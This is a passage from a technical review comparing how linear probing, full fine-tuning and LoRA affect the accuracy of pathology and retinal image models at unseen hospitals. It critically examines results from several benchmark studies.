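| Fine-tuning with SGD, first layer frozen | 99.5% | 94.3% | 5.2 |
| Full fine-tuning, AdamW | 99.5% | 95.7% | 3.8 |

At the new hospital, full fine-tuning with SGD scores 6.1 points below the probe, which is erosion, while full fine-tuning with AdamW scores 2.8 points above it. Both the probe and the tuned models score close to the maximum on internal data, so the tuned models lead there by only 1.2 or 1.3 points, and almost any drop beyond the probe's would count as erosion.

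The two sets of results come from different laboratories with different training recipes. Zhang and colleagues also chose their probe by its accuracy at the validation hospital, whereas Kumar and colleagues used only internal data. That choice probably favours the probe, which makes the loss of robustness under SGD somewhat less certain and strengthens the result for AdamW, where fine-tuning still beat the probe. The comparison is still the closest here to a direct test with all the labels, and in it the effect of fine-tuning on robustness depends on the optimizer.

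Zhang and colleagues also ran their feature-copying experiment on Camelyon17. A linear probe on the copy of CLIP scored 98.3% internally, slightly higher than a probe on the original CLIP, but 89.8% externally, 3.1 points lower. Learning features from only these hospitals' images can evidently reduce external accuracy. However, this experiment didn't test fine-tuning, because the copy started with random weights.

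### What the low-shot study compared

Few hospitals have 300,000 labelled patches. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) tested whether methods that improve robustness when labels are plentiful also do so when labels are scarce. On Camelyon17, it used the full training set and balanced subsets of 3,000, 15,000 and 30,000 patches. Its external scores come from the fourth hospital instead of the fifth, partly to save computation, so they aren't comparable with the ones above.

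They tested LP-FT and two ways of averaging weights. WiSE-FT interpolates weights, and a model soup averages the weights of several fine-tuned models. They applied each method to CLIP ViT-B/16 and to MSN ViT-B/16, an encoder pretrained on ImageNet without labels.

The gains below are in percentage points of external accuracy with all the training data, relative to a reference model that scored 80.1%.

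| Method | With MSN | With CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| LP-FT | +7.5 | +11.3 |
| WiSE-FT | +12.7 | +14.2 |
| Model soup | +11.7 | +9.5 |

These gains are weaker evidence for gentle tuning than they appear, because the reference model is MSN after full fine-tuning. They show that other recipes beat one version of full fine-tuning, but not whether that version did worse than a frozen encoder. In the CLIP column, the encoder differs as well as the method.

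Even within the MSN column, the recipes differ in learning rate as well as starting head. Singh and colleagues used a rate of 0.001 for the reference and 0.0001 for the fine-tuning stage of LP-FT. Lower rates preserved accuracy on shifted images in Nam and colleagues' experiments, so some of the 7.5 points may come from the lower rate.

The 11.3-point gain for LP-FT with CLIP is based on a score of 91.4%. Singh and colleagues also report an average over two runs of only 87.7%, with a standard deviation of 3.65. With that average, the gain is 7.6 points, practically the same as with MSN.

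### The interpolation that wasn't

WiSE-FT mixes a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, in proportions set by a number α. At α = 0 the result is the model before fine-tuning, at α = 1 it is the fine-tuned model, and at α = 0.5 it is the plain average of the two. For CLIP on Camelyon17, Singh and colleagues tried all three values and kept α = 1 because it had the highest internal accuracy.

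| α | Internal, full data | External, full data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.5% | 51.6% |
| 0.5 | 75.7% | 70.6% |
| 1 | 99.5% | 94.3% |

So the 14.2-point gain, the largest in the study's Camelyon17 results, comes from ordinary full fine-tuning of CLIP, starting from a head built from text, with no interpolation. It is evidence that full fine-tuning can do very well at another hospital. Singh and colleagues state the value of α, but in their summary they still credit WiSE-FT with improving robustness at every amount of data, so a reader could easily take the Camelyon17 gain as evidence for averaging weights.

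The starting head's knowledge of tumours can't explain much of the benefit. CLIP's text head, made from phrases such as "a photo of a tumor patch", was right 51.6% of the time at the external hospital, which is about chance. A model that starts near chance has almost no skill at the task to lose, so comparing its scores before and after fine-tuning can't reveal damage. Its low accuracy also explains why the halfway model, which averages it with the fine-tuned model, did so much worse than the fine-tuned model alone.

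A probe that Zhang and colleagues trained on the same kind of CLIP encoder reached 92.9%. The encoder's features therefore separate tumour from normal tissue well, but the text head doesn't classify them correctly. Fine-tuning could still damage those features, and only a comparison with a probe would detect the damage.

Singh and colleagues did interpolate for MSN. Because MSN has no text head, they averaged the linear probe with the LP-FT model at α = 0.5. The average scored about 92.8% externally, a gain of 5.2 points over LP-FT alone (about 87.6%). This gain doesn't depend on the weak reference model.

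### Losses with fewer labels

With the three smaller training sets, Singh and colleagues kept the reference encoder frozen and trained only a head. Lower accuracy than this reference can therefore show erosion, provided both models started from the same encoder. They also repeated part of the study with DINO ViT-B/16. The table gives the external accuracy of each frozen encoder and the change, in percentage points, from using LP-FT or an average of LP-FT and its probe.

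| Labelled patches | MSN, frozen | LP-FT | Averaged | DINO, frozen | LP-FT | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 79.1% | +2.4 | +2.4 | 86.4% | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| 15,000 | 79.0% | −3.1 | −2.7 | 83.9% | −4.4 | −2.3 |
| 30,000 | 77.4% | +0.9 | +1.8 | 82.7% | −2.5 | −2.3 |

LP-FT was worse than the frozen encoder in four of the six comparisons, including all three with DINO. LP-FT trains every weight in its second stage, so these losses count as erosion, which the method is meant to prevent. Averaging with the probe reduced the losses but did not eliminate them.

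The frozen encoders had an advantage in the choice of head, however. Singh and colleagues compared three kinds of head on a smaller MSN encoder and, for Camelyon17, kept the one with the highest internal accuracy. That head scores a patch by the angle between its features and a learned direction for each class. Its external accuracy averaged 75.7% over the small training sets, compared with 69.7% for ordinary logistic regression. They trained this head on randomly cropped, flipped and jittered images, but trained the logistic regression without these changes. The six-point difference is larger than any loss in the table, so the losses may reflect the head and its training images as much as damage to the encoder.

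Two runs of the same recipe could also differ widely. With 3,000 patches, LP-FT on CLIP scored about 87% externally in one run and 74% in the other, although the internal scores were within about 1.3 points of each other. A single-run loss of 2 or 3 points could easily be noise. LP-FT on CLIP also became less accurate on internal tests as the labels increased, falling from 87.6% with 3,000 patches to 76.1% with 30,000. More labels from the same hospitals shouldn't lower internal accuracy, so something probably went wrong in training, and the external score of 71.0% with 30,000 patches is weak evidence about the effect of changing hospitals.

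Full fine-tuning of CLIP from its text head gave the opposite result to LP-FT. Averaged over the three small training sets, it scored 91.2% internally and 87.7% externally, compared with 84.9% and 77.3% for frozen CLIP with a trained head. Full fine-tuning gained about 10 points at the new hospital from the same number of labels, with no loss of robustness.

Surprisingly, frozen DINO's external accuracy fell from 86.4% to 82.7% as the number of labelled patches rose from 3,000 to 30,000. The encoder didn't change, so the fall must come from the head. Fully tuned DINO scored 81.8% with all 302,436 patches, 4.6 points below frozen DINO with 3,000 patches. A frozen encoder with the full training set might have kept declining to about the same score, so this gap isn't clear evidence of erosion.

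### Correcting for internal accuracy

Singh and colleagues used a second measure, called effective robustness, to account for differences in internal accuracy. They fitted a curve to ordinary models and gave each method credit only for external accuracy above the curve. For Camelyon17 the curve is

logit(external) = 0.325 × logit(internal) + 0.665,

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Fully tuned CLIP scored 99.47% internally, for which the curve predicts 91.4% externally. It actually scored 94.3%, so its effective robustness is 2.9 points.

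That correction depends on the curve, which fits poorly on this benchmark. Its R² is 0.50, compared with 0.94 for ImageNet and 0.96 for a collection of wildlife photographs, so internal accuracy accounts for only about half the variation in external accuracy on the transformed scale. The Camelyon17 curve misses by an average of 3.4 points, which is more than fully tuned CLIP's margin above it. The two measures disagree in direction for LP-FT with MSN on the full data, which beat the reference by 7.5 points but finished 0.45 below the curve. Singh and colleagues sensibly recommend giving priority to the direct difference in external accuracy when the fit is this weak.

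The curve also makes erosion harder to study because Singh and colleagues fitted it to both frozen encoders trained on the small subsets and fully tuned models trained on the whole set. If full fine-tuning lowers external accuracy at a given internal accuracy, the curve already includes part of that effect, and the correction will hide that part.

### Stain colour

Adding more patches from each of only three training hospitals may do little to make a model robust. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) explains why. Most patients at two of the training hospitals had earlier-stage cancer, while nearly half of those at the third had later-stage disease. Stage is correlated with the size and number of tumours in the lymph nodes, and with other tissue features that help to identify tumour. Each hospital also has its own stain colours, so a model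 can recognise the hospital by colour and use that to guess what the tissue is likely to show.

This association comes from which three hospitals happened to take part. If colour and stage are unrelated across hospitals in general, hundreds of hospitals would show almost no link between them, but three easily could. Labelling a million more patches from the same three would only add evidence for the misleading pattern. Gao and colleagues prove a version of this for linear regression, showing that a model trained on unaltered data has a high error at new sites when there are fewer training sites than features that vary between sites. This could explain why frozen DINO did worse when given more labels, although Singh and colleagues did not test this explanation.

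Augmentation means randomly altering the training images while keeping their labels. Ordinary augmentations such as flipping a patch don't help with stain differences, because they don't change the colours. Gao and colleagues used Stain Color Jitter, which varies each patch's colour along the axes of haematoxylin and eosin, the two dyes in the slides. The model then trains on similar tissue in many shades, so colour no longer reliably indicates the hospital. The method doesn't change the shapes of the cells, whereas attempts to erase every difference between hospitals can distort those shapes and remove stage-related features that would be useful at a new hospital.

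Gao and colleagues report that their augmentation raised external accuracy on Camelyon17 to 90.5%, from 75.3% with the generic augmentations and invariance methods they compared. This 15.2-point gain is larger than the effect of the optimizer on any encoder that Kumar and colleagues tested. A comparison between a frozen encoder and a fully tuned one is therefore hard to interpret unless both were trained with the same augmentation.

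A model trained at one hospital can't learn the false link between colour and stage from differences between training hospitals. But it also has no examples of another laboratory's stain, so artificially varying the colour of its training slides should still help. This may help full fine-tuning more than linear probing, because full fine-tuning can make the encoder's features less sensitive to stain, while a probe can only reweight existing features. If so, full fine-tuning could improve an encoder when slide colours vary, even though it damages the encoder when all the slides look alike.

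## Pathology models tuned for mitotic figures and lung tumour patterns

The encoders that Kumar, Singh and their colleagues tuned on Camelyon17 were pretrained on photographs and other general images. Pathology foundation models are pretrained on millions of patches of digitised tissue, usually without labels, so their features should suit a diagnostic task better before any tuning. If feature distortion theory is right, full fine-tuning could damage these features more, and a linear probe is more likely to outperform it at another hospital.

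### Four pathology encoders, frozen and fully tuned

*Benchmarking Pathology Foundation Models* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) compares linear probing, full fine-tuning and LoRA on four pathology encoders (CTransPath, Lunit, Phikon and UNI), each adapted to four tasks. This comparison can show whether fine-tuning makes the encoders less robust. Each task had one dataset for training and internal tests, and two or three more used only for testing. UNI, the largest encoder, has 303 million weights and was pretrained on about 100 million patches. The table averages accuracy over the four encoders.

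| Task | Test set | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer detection | PCam (internal) | 88.9% | 90.5% | 92.9% |
| | BACH | 78.6% | 74.1% | 82.7% |
| | BRACS | 63.1% | 66.6% | 69.7% |
| Colorectal tissue type | Kather19 (internal) | 97.5% | 97.5% | 98.4% |
| | Kather16 | 84.1% | 81.9% | 85.6% |
| | CRC-TP | 78.1% | 67.1% | 79.8% |
| Colorectal cancer detection | KBSMC Colon I (internal) | 89.5% | 91.6% | 90.5% |
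| | KBSMC Colon II (same hospital, new scanner) | 79.9% | 83.5% | 87.8% |
| | Chaoyang | 71.9% | 67.9% | 72.4% |
| | DigestPath | 78.7% | 80.5% | 83.3% |
| Prostate cancer grade | PANDA (internal) | 87.9% | 92.4% | 89.9% |
| | AGGC22 | 73.7% | 72.5% | 74.7% |
| | UBC | 78.3% | 71.1% | 77.5% |

Full fine-tuning beat the probe in 13 of the 16 internal comparisons but lost to it in 25 of the 32 comparisons on the eight other datasets, excluding KBSMC Colon II. Its average accuracy was higher than the probe's internally (93.0% versus 91.0%) but lower on those eight datasets (72.7% versus 75.8%). This is erosion as defined earlier, and both methods used the same encoder and labels in each comparison.

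In their summary, Lee and colleagues pooled all 13 test sets and found that linear probing beat full fine-tuning 56% of the time. The two methods look about equal because this count combines full fine-tuning's wins on internal test sets with its losses on external ones.

Most of the test data probably came from centres that supplied no training labels, though Lee and colleagues don't name a hospital for every dataset. Chaoyang comes from a hospital in Beijing and CRC-TP from Coventry and Warwickshire in England. Kather16 comes from Mannheim, but they don't name a hospital for Kather19, so the two datasets may share a source.

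Some of these shifts involve more than a change of hospital. PCam shows lymph nodes, while BACH and BRACS show breast tissue. Lee and colleagues resized all images to 224 pixels wide. CRC-TP's patches were originally 150 pixels wide and Kather19's were 224, so cells in CRC-TP probably look about 1.5 times as large. Full fine-tuning did worst on CRC-TP, where it scored 11 points below the probe. Without that dataset, its average deficit on external data shrinks from 3.1 points to 2.0.

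The colorectal cancer task most closely resembles a hospital tuning a model on its own slides, because all its training images came from one institution. At Chaoyang, full fine-tuning was less accurate than the probe with every encoder. On DigestPath it was more accurate on average, but only because of Lunit, which reached 78.5% with full fine-tuning and 68.2% with the probe.

Freezing UNI's encoder did not prevent a large drop in performance when the training hospital changed its scanner. The linear probe's score fell from 91.8% on KBSMC Colon I to 70.2% on KBSMC Colon II, while the fully tuned model's fell from 92.3% to 82.8%. A probe can evidently depend heavily on features that vary with the scanner.

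Lee and colleagues used internal validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, so the external data did not influence that decision. They report one score for each combination, without confidence intervals or repeated runs, so a difference of a point or two for a single encoder is weak evidence. The 32 comparisons are also not independent, since each tuned model appears in at least two of them. The overall pattern is still hard to explain by chance.

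However, a bad training recipe could explain it. Lee and colleagues say they used the Adam optimizer with default settings, but they give no learning rate. The default in PyTorch, the software they used, is 0.001, which is 100 times the peak rate in Nam and colleagues' experiments with CLIP. If Lee and colleagues kept that default for full fine-tuning, some loss of robustness would be unsurprising. The internal scores on PCam may also reflect a bad recipe, because the fully tuned UNI scored 90.4% and its probe 91.6%, although full fine-tuning could in principle have matched the probe by leaving the encoder unchanged.

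LoRA averaged 78.2% accuracy, beating full fine-tuning in 30 of the 32 external comparisons and the probe in 26. Training half of each encoder's layers averaged 74.9%, between full fine-tuning and the probe. The journal version, *Benchmarking pathology foundation models* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025), extends the work to 20 datasets and adds survival prediction from whole slides. Its results again favour parameter-efficient tuning for adapting a model to different datasets for the same classification task.

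### Lung tumours, where tuning helped

Lung adenocarcinoma, a common lung cancer, grows in five main patterns. Patients with mainly lepidic tumours tend to do well, while those with mainly solid or micropapillary tumours tend to do poorly. In *Attention-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Predominant Growth Pattern Prediction in Lung Adenocarcinoma*, Perez-Herrera, Garcia-Gonzalez and Lopez-Linares (2026) trained models to recognise the predominant pattern on a slide. They used five pathology encoders and ViT-L, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

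The tuning labels came from ANORAK, a collection of annotated regions from 49 slides in a multi-centre cohort. Perez-Herrera and colleagues cut these regions into 3,226 training patches and 859 validation patches, then tested on DHMC, a set of 143 slides from Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center in the United States. In the simpler of two tests, a classifier trained on ANORAK labelled every patch of a DHMC slide, and the slide received the most common label. This majority voting needs no training labels from Dartmouth, so it is a proper external test.

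The second test used attention-based multiple instance learning (ABMIL), which learns from slide labels how much weight to give each patch. Perez-Herrera and colleagues trained this part on some DHMC slides and tested it on others, using five-fold cross-validation. Only the encoder was tuned elsewhere, so the ABMIL scores don't measure how a finished model performs at a new hospital. The table gives weighted F1, the average of the five patterns' F1 scores weighted by how many slides show each pattern.

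| Encoder | Voting, frozen | Voting, tuned | Change | ABMIL, frozen | ABMIL, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L (ImageNet) | 0.338 | 0.651 | +0.313 | 0.594 | 0.684 |
| UNIv1 | 0.541 | 0.655 | +0.114 | 0.638 | 0.725 |
| UNIv2 | 0.567 | 0.656 | +0.089 | 0.693 | 0.672 |
| Virchow2 | 0.577 | 0.639 | +0.062 | 0.697 | 0.433 |
| CONCH | 0.486 | 0.648 | +0.162 | 0.704 | 0.726 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.547 | 0.663 | +0.116 | 0.671 | 0.788 |

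The ImageNet encoder's score nearly doubled under majority voting, but its frozen features were so poor for this task that fine-tuning could hardly have made them worse. The five pathology encoders are a better test of whether fine-tuning reduces robustness, and all of them improved, by 0.11 on average.

Perez-Herrera and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001, the same as Nam and colleagues' peak rate, and varied the hue, saturation and brightness of the training patches. Both choices should protect accuracy at a new hospital. Lee and colleagues also varied colour, so the learning rate is more likely to explain the opposite results, although the tasks and most of the encoders also differ.

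The external gains are surprising because fine-tuning could barely improve the internal scores. On the ANORAK validation patches, the frozen pathology encoders already agreed almost perfectly with the expert labels, with a kappa above 0.965 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). These patches were unusually easy because Perez-Herrera and colleagues kept only those that showed a single growth pattern. Real slides also have patches with mixed patterns, and fine-tuning may have helped mainly with those. If so, part of the gain reflects the harder task at Dartmouth rather than the change of hospital.

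The test set is also small and uneven, with 59 acinar and 51 solid slides but only 5 papillary ones, so weighted F1 is a poor measure of performance on the rarer patterns. The reported spreads of the voting scores are 0.01 to 0.07, and Perez-Herrera and colleagues don't mention repeating the encoder tuning with different random seeds. They used ANORAK validation data to decide when to stop tuning, so DHMC influenced model selection only in the ABMIL test.

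Under ABMIL, four of the six encoders improved, UNIv2 lost 0.021 and Virchow2 lost 0.264. Despite this loss, the voting results suggest that Virchow2's tuned features still carried useful information about growth patterns, because the ANORAK classifier reached 0.639 on DHMC with the same tuned encoder. Perez-Herrera and colleagues suggest that the cause may be sensitivity to training settings, or the compression of Virchow2's 2,560 features to 512. Compression alone can't explain the loss, because the frozen encoder's features went through the same compression and scored 0.697. The ABMIL stage probably trained badly on the tuned features.

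### Classifying mitotic figures in unfamiliar tumours

Mitotic figures are cells that were dividing when the tissue was preserved. Pathologists count them to judge how aggressive a tumour is, but many other cells look similar. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, Ammeling, Ganz and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately six adapted pathology encoders tell the two apart. The encoders ranged from Phikon, with 86 million weights, to H-optimus-0 and Prov-GigaPath, with about a billion each.

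Ammeling and colleagues first trained on 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% of the labels in two collections. CCMCT has 44,880 mitotic figures and 27,965 look-alikes from a single type of canine tumour. MIDOG 2022 has 11,051 mitotic figures and 9,501 look-alikes from five types of human and canine tumour. They ran each setting five times. When they pooled results across encoders, LoRA beat linear probing at every data size, and with 10% of the CCMCT data it came close to its full-data score.

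The published full-data average scores on CCMCT and MIDOG 2022 are identical for all nine linear probes and three of the four end-to-end networks. Two such different datasets are very unlikely to give the same results, so one set of scores was probably copied by mistake.

In a separate experiment that bears on robustness, Ammeling and colleagues trained on one MIDOG tumour type at a time and used the other four only for testing, again with five runs each. They chose the stopping point by validation loss. The table gives the average AUROC on the tumour type used for training (seen) and on the others (unseen).

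| Encoder | Linear probing, seen | Unseen | LoRA, seen | Unseen | Full fine-tuning, seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.76 | not tested | not tested |
| UNI | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.80 | not tested | not tested |
| Virchow | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| Virchow2 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.87 | not tested | not tested |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.85 | not tested | not tested |
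| H-optimus-0 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.88 | not tested | not tested |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.63 | 0.53 | not tested | not tested | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| ViT-H (ImageNet) | 0.68 | 0.56 | not tested | not tested | 0.83 | 0.75 |

Fine-tuning the pathology encoders with LoRA raised their AUROC on unseen tumours by 0.15 to 0.22. H-optimus-0's AUROC was 0.13 lower on unseen tumours than on seen ones before fine-tuning, and only 0.02 lower afterwards. A frozen encoder is therefore not always the most robust choice, even when it was pretrained on half a million slides.

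The probes were at a disadvantage, though, because Ammeling and colleagues trained them on features from unaltered images, while the LoRA and end-to-end models trained on images with random changes to colour, sharpness and orientation. Gao and colleagues gained 15 points on Camelyon17 from colour changes designed for stains, so some of LoRA's advantage on unseen tumours may come from the altered images. They can't easily explain all of it, because LoRA also did much better than the probes on the tumours used in training.

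Full fine-tuning raised the two ImageNet encoders' scores on unseen tumours by about 0.2, but probes on the frozen encoders were barely better than guessing, so there was almost no performance for fine-tuning to reduce. The study didn't test any pathology encoder both frozen and fully fine-tuned. The results also can't establish that LoRA is more robust than full fine-tuning, because the LoRA models with the best scores had pathology pretraining and the fully fine-tuned models did not. The closest comparison is between two small vision transformers pretrained on general images. On unseen tumours, one scored 0.75 with LoRA and the other scored 0.76 with full fine-tuning.

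Testing on an unseen tumour type also differs from testing at an unseen hospital. Going from canine lymphoma to human breast cancer changes the species, the tissue and usually the scanner, while canine lymphoma and canine lung cancer slides were scanned on the same model of scanner. Ammeling and colleagues don't say how many hospitals or laboratories supplied each tumour type. Their standard deviations on unseen tumours range from 0.02 to 0.09 for LoRA on the pathology encoders. They found LoRA's AUROC advantage over probing statistically significant for every encoder, but they treated 100 results from only five training domains as separate observations, which overstates the certainty.

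### Why the ranking reversed for detection

Finding mitotic figures in a large image is harder than classifying cells that someone has already marked. In *Beyond Classification*, Banerjee, Teimoury and colleagues (2026) built detectors on six frozen pathology encoders and compared them with a fully tuned ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They combined each encoder with three standard detection modules (RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR) and trained the modules in every case. These modules are much larger than the linear head used in probing.

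Banerjee and colleagues trained on 333 slides from MIDOG++, which covers seven domains, and used 71 for validation and 71 for internal tests. The external set was TUPAC16, with 71 cases of human breast cancer. They don't name the hospitals that supplied either collection, so some TUPAC16 cases could come from a hospital that also contributed to MIDOG++.

The fully tuned ResNet-50 had the best internal F1, and frozen H-optimus-0 had the best external F1, both with RetinaNet. The table also gives the FROC area (maximum 8), which measures how many mitotic figures a detector finds as its threshold varies, up to eight false alarms per image.

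| Model with RetinaNet | F1, internal | F1, external | FROC area, internal | FROC area, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fully tuned | 0.792 | 0.719 | 5.69 | 4.69 |
| H-optimus-0, frozen | 0.772 | 0.735 | 5.49 | 4.59 |
| ResNet-50, frozen | 0.717 | 0.669 | 4.88 | 4.09 |

The fully tuned ResNet-50 still led on FROC area at TUPAC16, so the reversal depends on the alarm threshold. F1 is calculated at one threshold for each detector, which Banerjee and colleagues set on validation data. On the external set, the share of ResNet-50's alarms that were correct fell from 81% to 68%, and the share of mitotic figures it found fell from 78% to 76%. H-optimus-0's share of correct alarms fell from 82% to 72%, but the share of figures it found rose from 73% to 75%. Its threshold happened to suit the new images better than ResNet-50's did. A hospital that reset the threshold on a few of its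 own slides might remove the difference in F1.

The reversal appears in other pairs of models too. With the same detection module, the frozen pathology encoders beat the fully tuned ResNet-50 on F1 in 1 of 18 internal comparisons and 10 of 18 external ones. On FROC area, they beat it in none of the internal comparisons and 5 of the external ones. The frozen encoders therefore seem to lose less performance at a new site, even if they don't usually overtake the ResNet-50 on FROC area.

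These differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% confidence intervals for external F1 are 0.71 to 0.76 for H-optimus-0 and 0.68 to 0.74 for ResNet-50. They reflect only the choice of slides, because Banerjee and colleagues trained every model with one fixed random seed. Internal F1 also gave almost no basis for choosing the frozen model. H-optimus-0 with RetinaNet beat H-optimus-1 with Faster R-CNN by 0.0001 on that measure, and H-optimus-1 scored 0.712 on TUPAC16, slightly below the tuned ResNet-50.

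The reversal also does not show that fine-tuning damaged an encoder, because ResNet-50 and H-optimus-0 are different networks with different pretraining. H-optimus-0 had already been trained on slides, while ResNet-50 had to learn tissue features from MIDOG++. The fair comparison is between the two versions of ResNet-50. Full fine-tuning raised its external F1 by 0.050 with RetinaNet and by 0.030 with Faster R-CNN. With Deformable DETR, it lowered F1 by 0.004, which is far less than the uncertainty in either score. Banerjee and colleagues propose adapting the pathology encoders with LoRA next, and they leave open whether the advantage on TUPAC16 would remain.

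## Retinal models tuned on one dataset and tested on others

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors look for this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, in colour photographs of the retina (fundus photographs). They usually grade it from 0 (none) to 4 (the most severe), and a patient with grade 2 or above should normally see a specialist. Public collections of graded photographs exist for several countries, so researchers can train a model on one collection and test it on another.

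RETFound, from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, is a widely used pretrained encoder for fundus photographs. It is a vision transformer with about 303 million weights. Its developers took a masked autoencoder pretrained on everyday photographs and trained it further, by the same method, on 904,170 fundus photographs. *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data* (Engelmann and Bernabeu, 2025) estimates that the final training run cost over $10,000. Few hospitals could repeat that training, so most would adapt the finished encoder to their own labels.

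### What the FOCUS benchmark tests

In *FOCUS*, Restrepo, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether adapting a foundation model to fundus photographs helps only on the training dataset or also on others. They assembled ten public datasets from Brazil, India, China, France, Germany and Spain, and converted the labels into three yes-or-no tasks: any diabetic retinopathy, retinopathy that needs referral, and signs of glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. They evaluated ten vision encoders, six vision-language models and six multimodal language models, which take an image and a question and reply in words.

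Restrepo and colleagues externally tested only the language models after tuning. They trained each encoder's linear probe on one part of a dataset and tested it on another part of the same dataset. They didn't fully fine-tune any model. The averages below therefore show how well frozen features work in many places, but not whether a classifier trained in one place works in another.

| Model type | Method | Mean AUROC | Mean calibration error |
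|---|---|---|---|
| General vision encoders | Linear probe | 0.828 | 0.209 |
| Eye-specific vision encoders | Linear probe | 0.667 | 0.231 |
| General vision-language models | Linear probe | 0.829 | 0.201 |
| Eye-specific vision-language models | Linear probe | 0.773 | 0.182 |
| General language models | Prompt only | 0.658 | 0.388 |
| Medical language models | Prompt only | 0.803 | 0.194 |

To compute the calibration error, Restrepo and colleagues sorted cases into ten groups by predicted probability. They compared the average prediction in each group with the share of cases that had the disease, then averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. The probes' errors were about 0.2, partly because the researchers weighted the two classes equally in training, as if half the patients were ill. This makes the predicted probabilities too high wherever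 disease is rare.

The low average for eye-specific vision encoders also needs caution, because probes on two of the seven, both versions of RETFound, scored exactly 0.50 on all ten datasets. That looks more like a fault in extracting the features than poor features. Without those two, the group's average rises to about 0.73, still well below the general encoders. The other four RETFound versions averaged about 0.70, so RETFound's frozen features seem weak here, at least for a linear head.

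### Language models tuned on Brazilian photographs

Restrepo and colleagues used LoRA to tune the six language models on two Brazilian datasets, BRSET, which was taken with ordinary desktop cameras, and mBRSET, which was taken with a mobile device. They trained 36 sets of LoRA weights, one for each combination of model, dataset and task. They then tested each tuned model on held-out images from its own dataset (36 internal tests) and on every other dataset that had labels for the task (192 external tests).

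These models could already answer the questions before tuning, so a drop in their scores on external datasets would show that tuning had weakened an ability they already had. On average, those scores did not drop. The changes below compare each tuned model with its untuned version on the same images.

| Measure | Change, internal | Change, external | 95% interval, external |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | +0.004 | +0.002 | −0.002 to +0.006 |
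| Accuracy | +0.033 | +0.012 | +0.005 to +0.021 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | −0.040 | −0.018 | −0.026 to −0.009 |

Tuning barely changed how well the models ranked diseased eyes above healthy ones (AUROC). It mostly improved how they converted their scores into yes-or-no answers and probabilities, and less than half of that improvement carried over to other datasets. This is only modest evidence that LoRA is safe, because one pass through the data barely raised AUROC on the tuning dataset, and a larger gain there might still worsen performance on other datasets.

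The averages also hide differences between models and tasks. The intervals are probably too narrow, because many of the 192 external tests share a tuned model. For glaucoma, an external test can also use a different definition of the disease. The Brazilian BRSET label marks an enlarged cup in the optic disc, whereas the Spanish PAPILA label records a diagnosis of definite or suspected glaucoma. A model could apply the BRSET definition perfectly and still have some of its predictions marked wrong on PAPILA.

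Restrepo and colleagues calculated each model's score from the probability that its first output would be "yes", but one of the six models, LLaVA-NeXT, often produced blank space before its answer. Tuning could therefore change LLaVA-NeXT's score simply by training it to put the answer first.

A supplementary experiment shows more clearly what happens when tuning improves performance on the dataset used for tuning. Restrepo and colleagues tuned two large models, Gemma-3-27B and the related medical model MedGemma-27B, on all three BRSET tasks together. They used seven LoRA settings, four of which appear below. A number called alpha scales the correction that LoRA adds to the weights, so a larger alpha allows a stronger change. The last row shows results with LoRA restricted to the query and value matrices in the attention layers.

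| LoRA setting | Gemma AUROC change, internal | Gemma, external | MedGemma, internal | MedGemma, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (alpha 16) | +0.089 | +0.021 | +0.021 | +0.033 |
| Alpha 8 | +0.052 | +0.007 | +0.019 | +0.024 |
| Alpha 32 | +0.096 | +0.062 | +0.025 | +0.028 |
| Query and value matrices only | +0.057 | −0.007 | +0.008 | +0.017 |

Gemma did best at other hospitals with alpha 32, which suggests that a stronger change to the weights is not always more harmful elsewhere. The setting that changed the fewest kinds of matrix produced the only clear external loss, and it was very small. However, Gemma had little performance to lose, since before tuning its average AUROC across the benchmark was 0.651 and its calibration error was 0.556. MedGemma is the more demanding test because it started at an AUROC of 0.770, and it too improved externally under all seven settings. Restrepo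 and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these changes, so the ranking of the settings could easily differ in another run.

### Frozen and fully tuned encoders on the same external images

Zoellin, Merk and colleagues (2024) made the comparison missing from FOCUS in an earlier paper, *Block Expanded DINORET*. They trained four encoders to grade diabetic retinopathy, each by linear probing and, separately, by full fine-tuning. They trained on one of four datasets at a time and tested on the other three.

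| Dataset | Country | Images | Where the photographs come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS | India | 3,662 | Rural sites with varied conditions |
| DRTiD | China | 1,550 | A diabetic eye study in Shanghai |
| IDRiD | India | 513 | One eye clinic with one model of camera |
| Messidor-2 | France | 1,744 | A collection taken with one model of camera |

Tuning on IDRiD most closely resembles a hospital tuning a model on its own images. The four encoders were RETFound, DINOv2 and two versions of DINOv2 adapted to fundus photographs, DINORET and BE DINORET. DINOv2 is a vision transformer pretrained on more than 140 million everyday photographs. The DINOv2 model used here has 86 million weights, less than a third as many as RETFound.

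Four encoders and twelve pairs of training and test datasets give 48 external comparisons between a linear probe on a frozen encoder and full fine-tuning. There are 20 internal comparisons, because Zoellin and colleagues also included PAPILA. Their main measure, quadratic weighted kappa, penalises larger grading errors more heavily. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the frozen encoder did better. The internal shares assume there were no ties.

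| Measure | Frozen better, internal | Frozen better, external |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 20% | 40% |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 10% | 21% |
| Accuracy over five grades | 10% | 46% |
| F1 | 10% | 44% |
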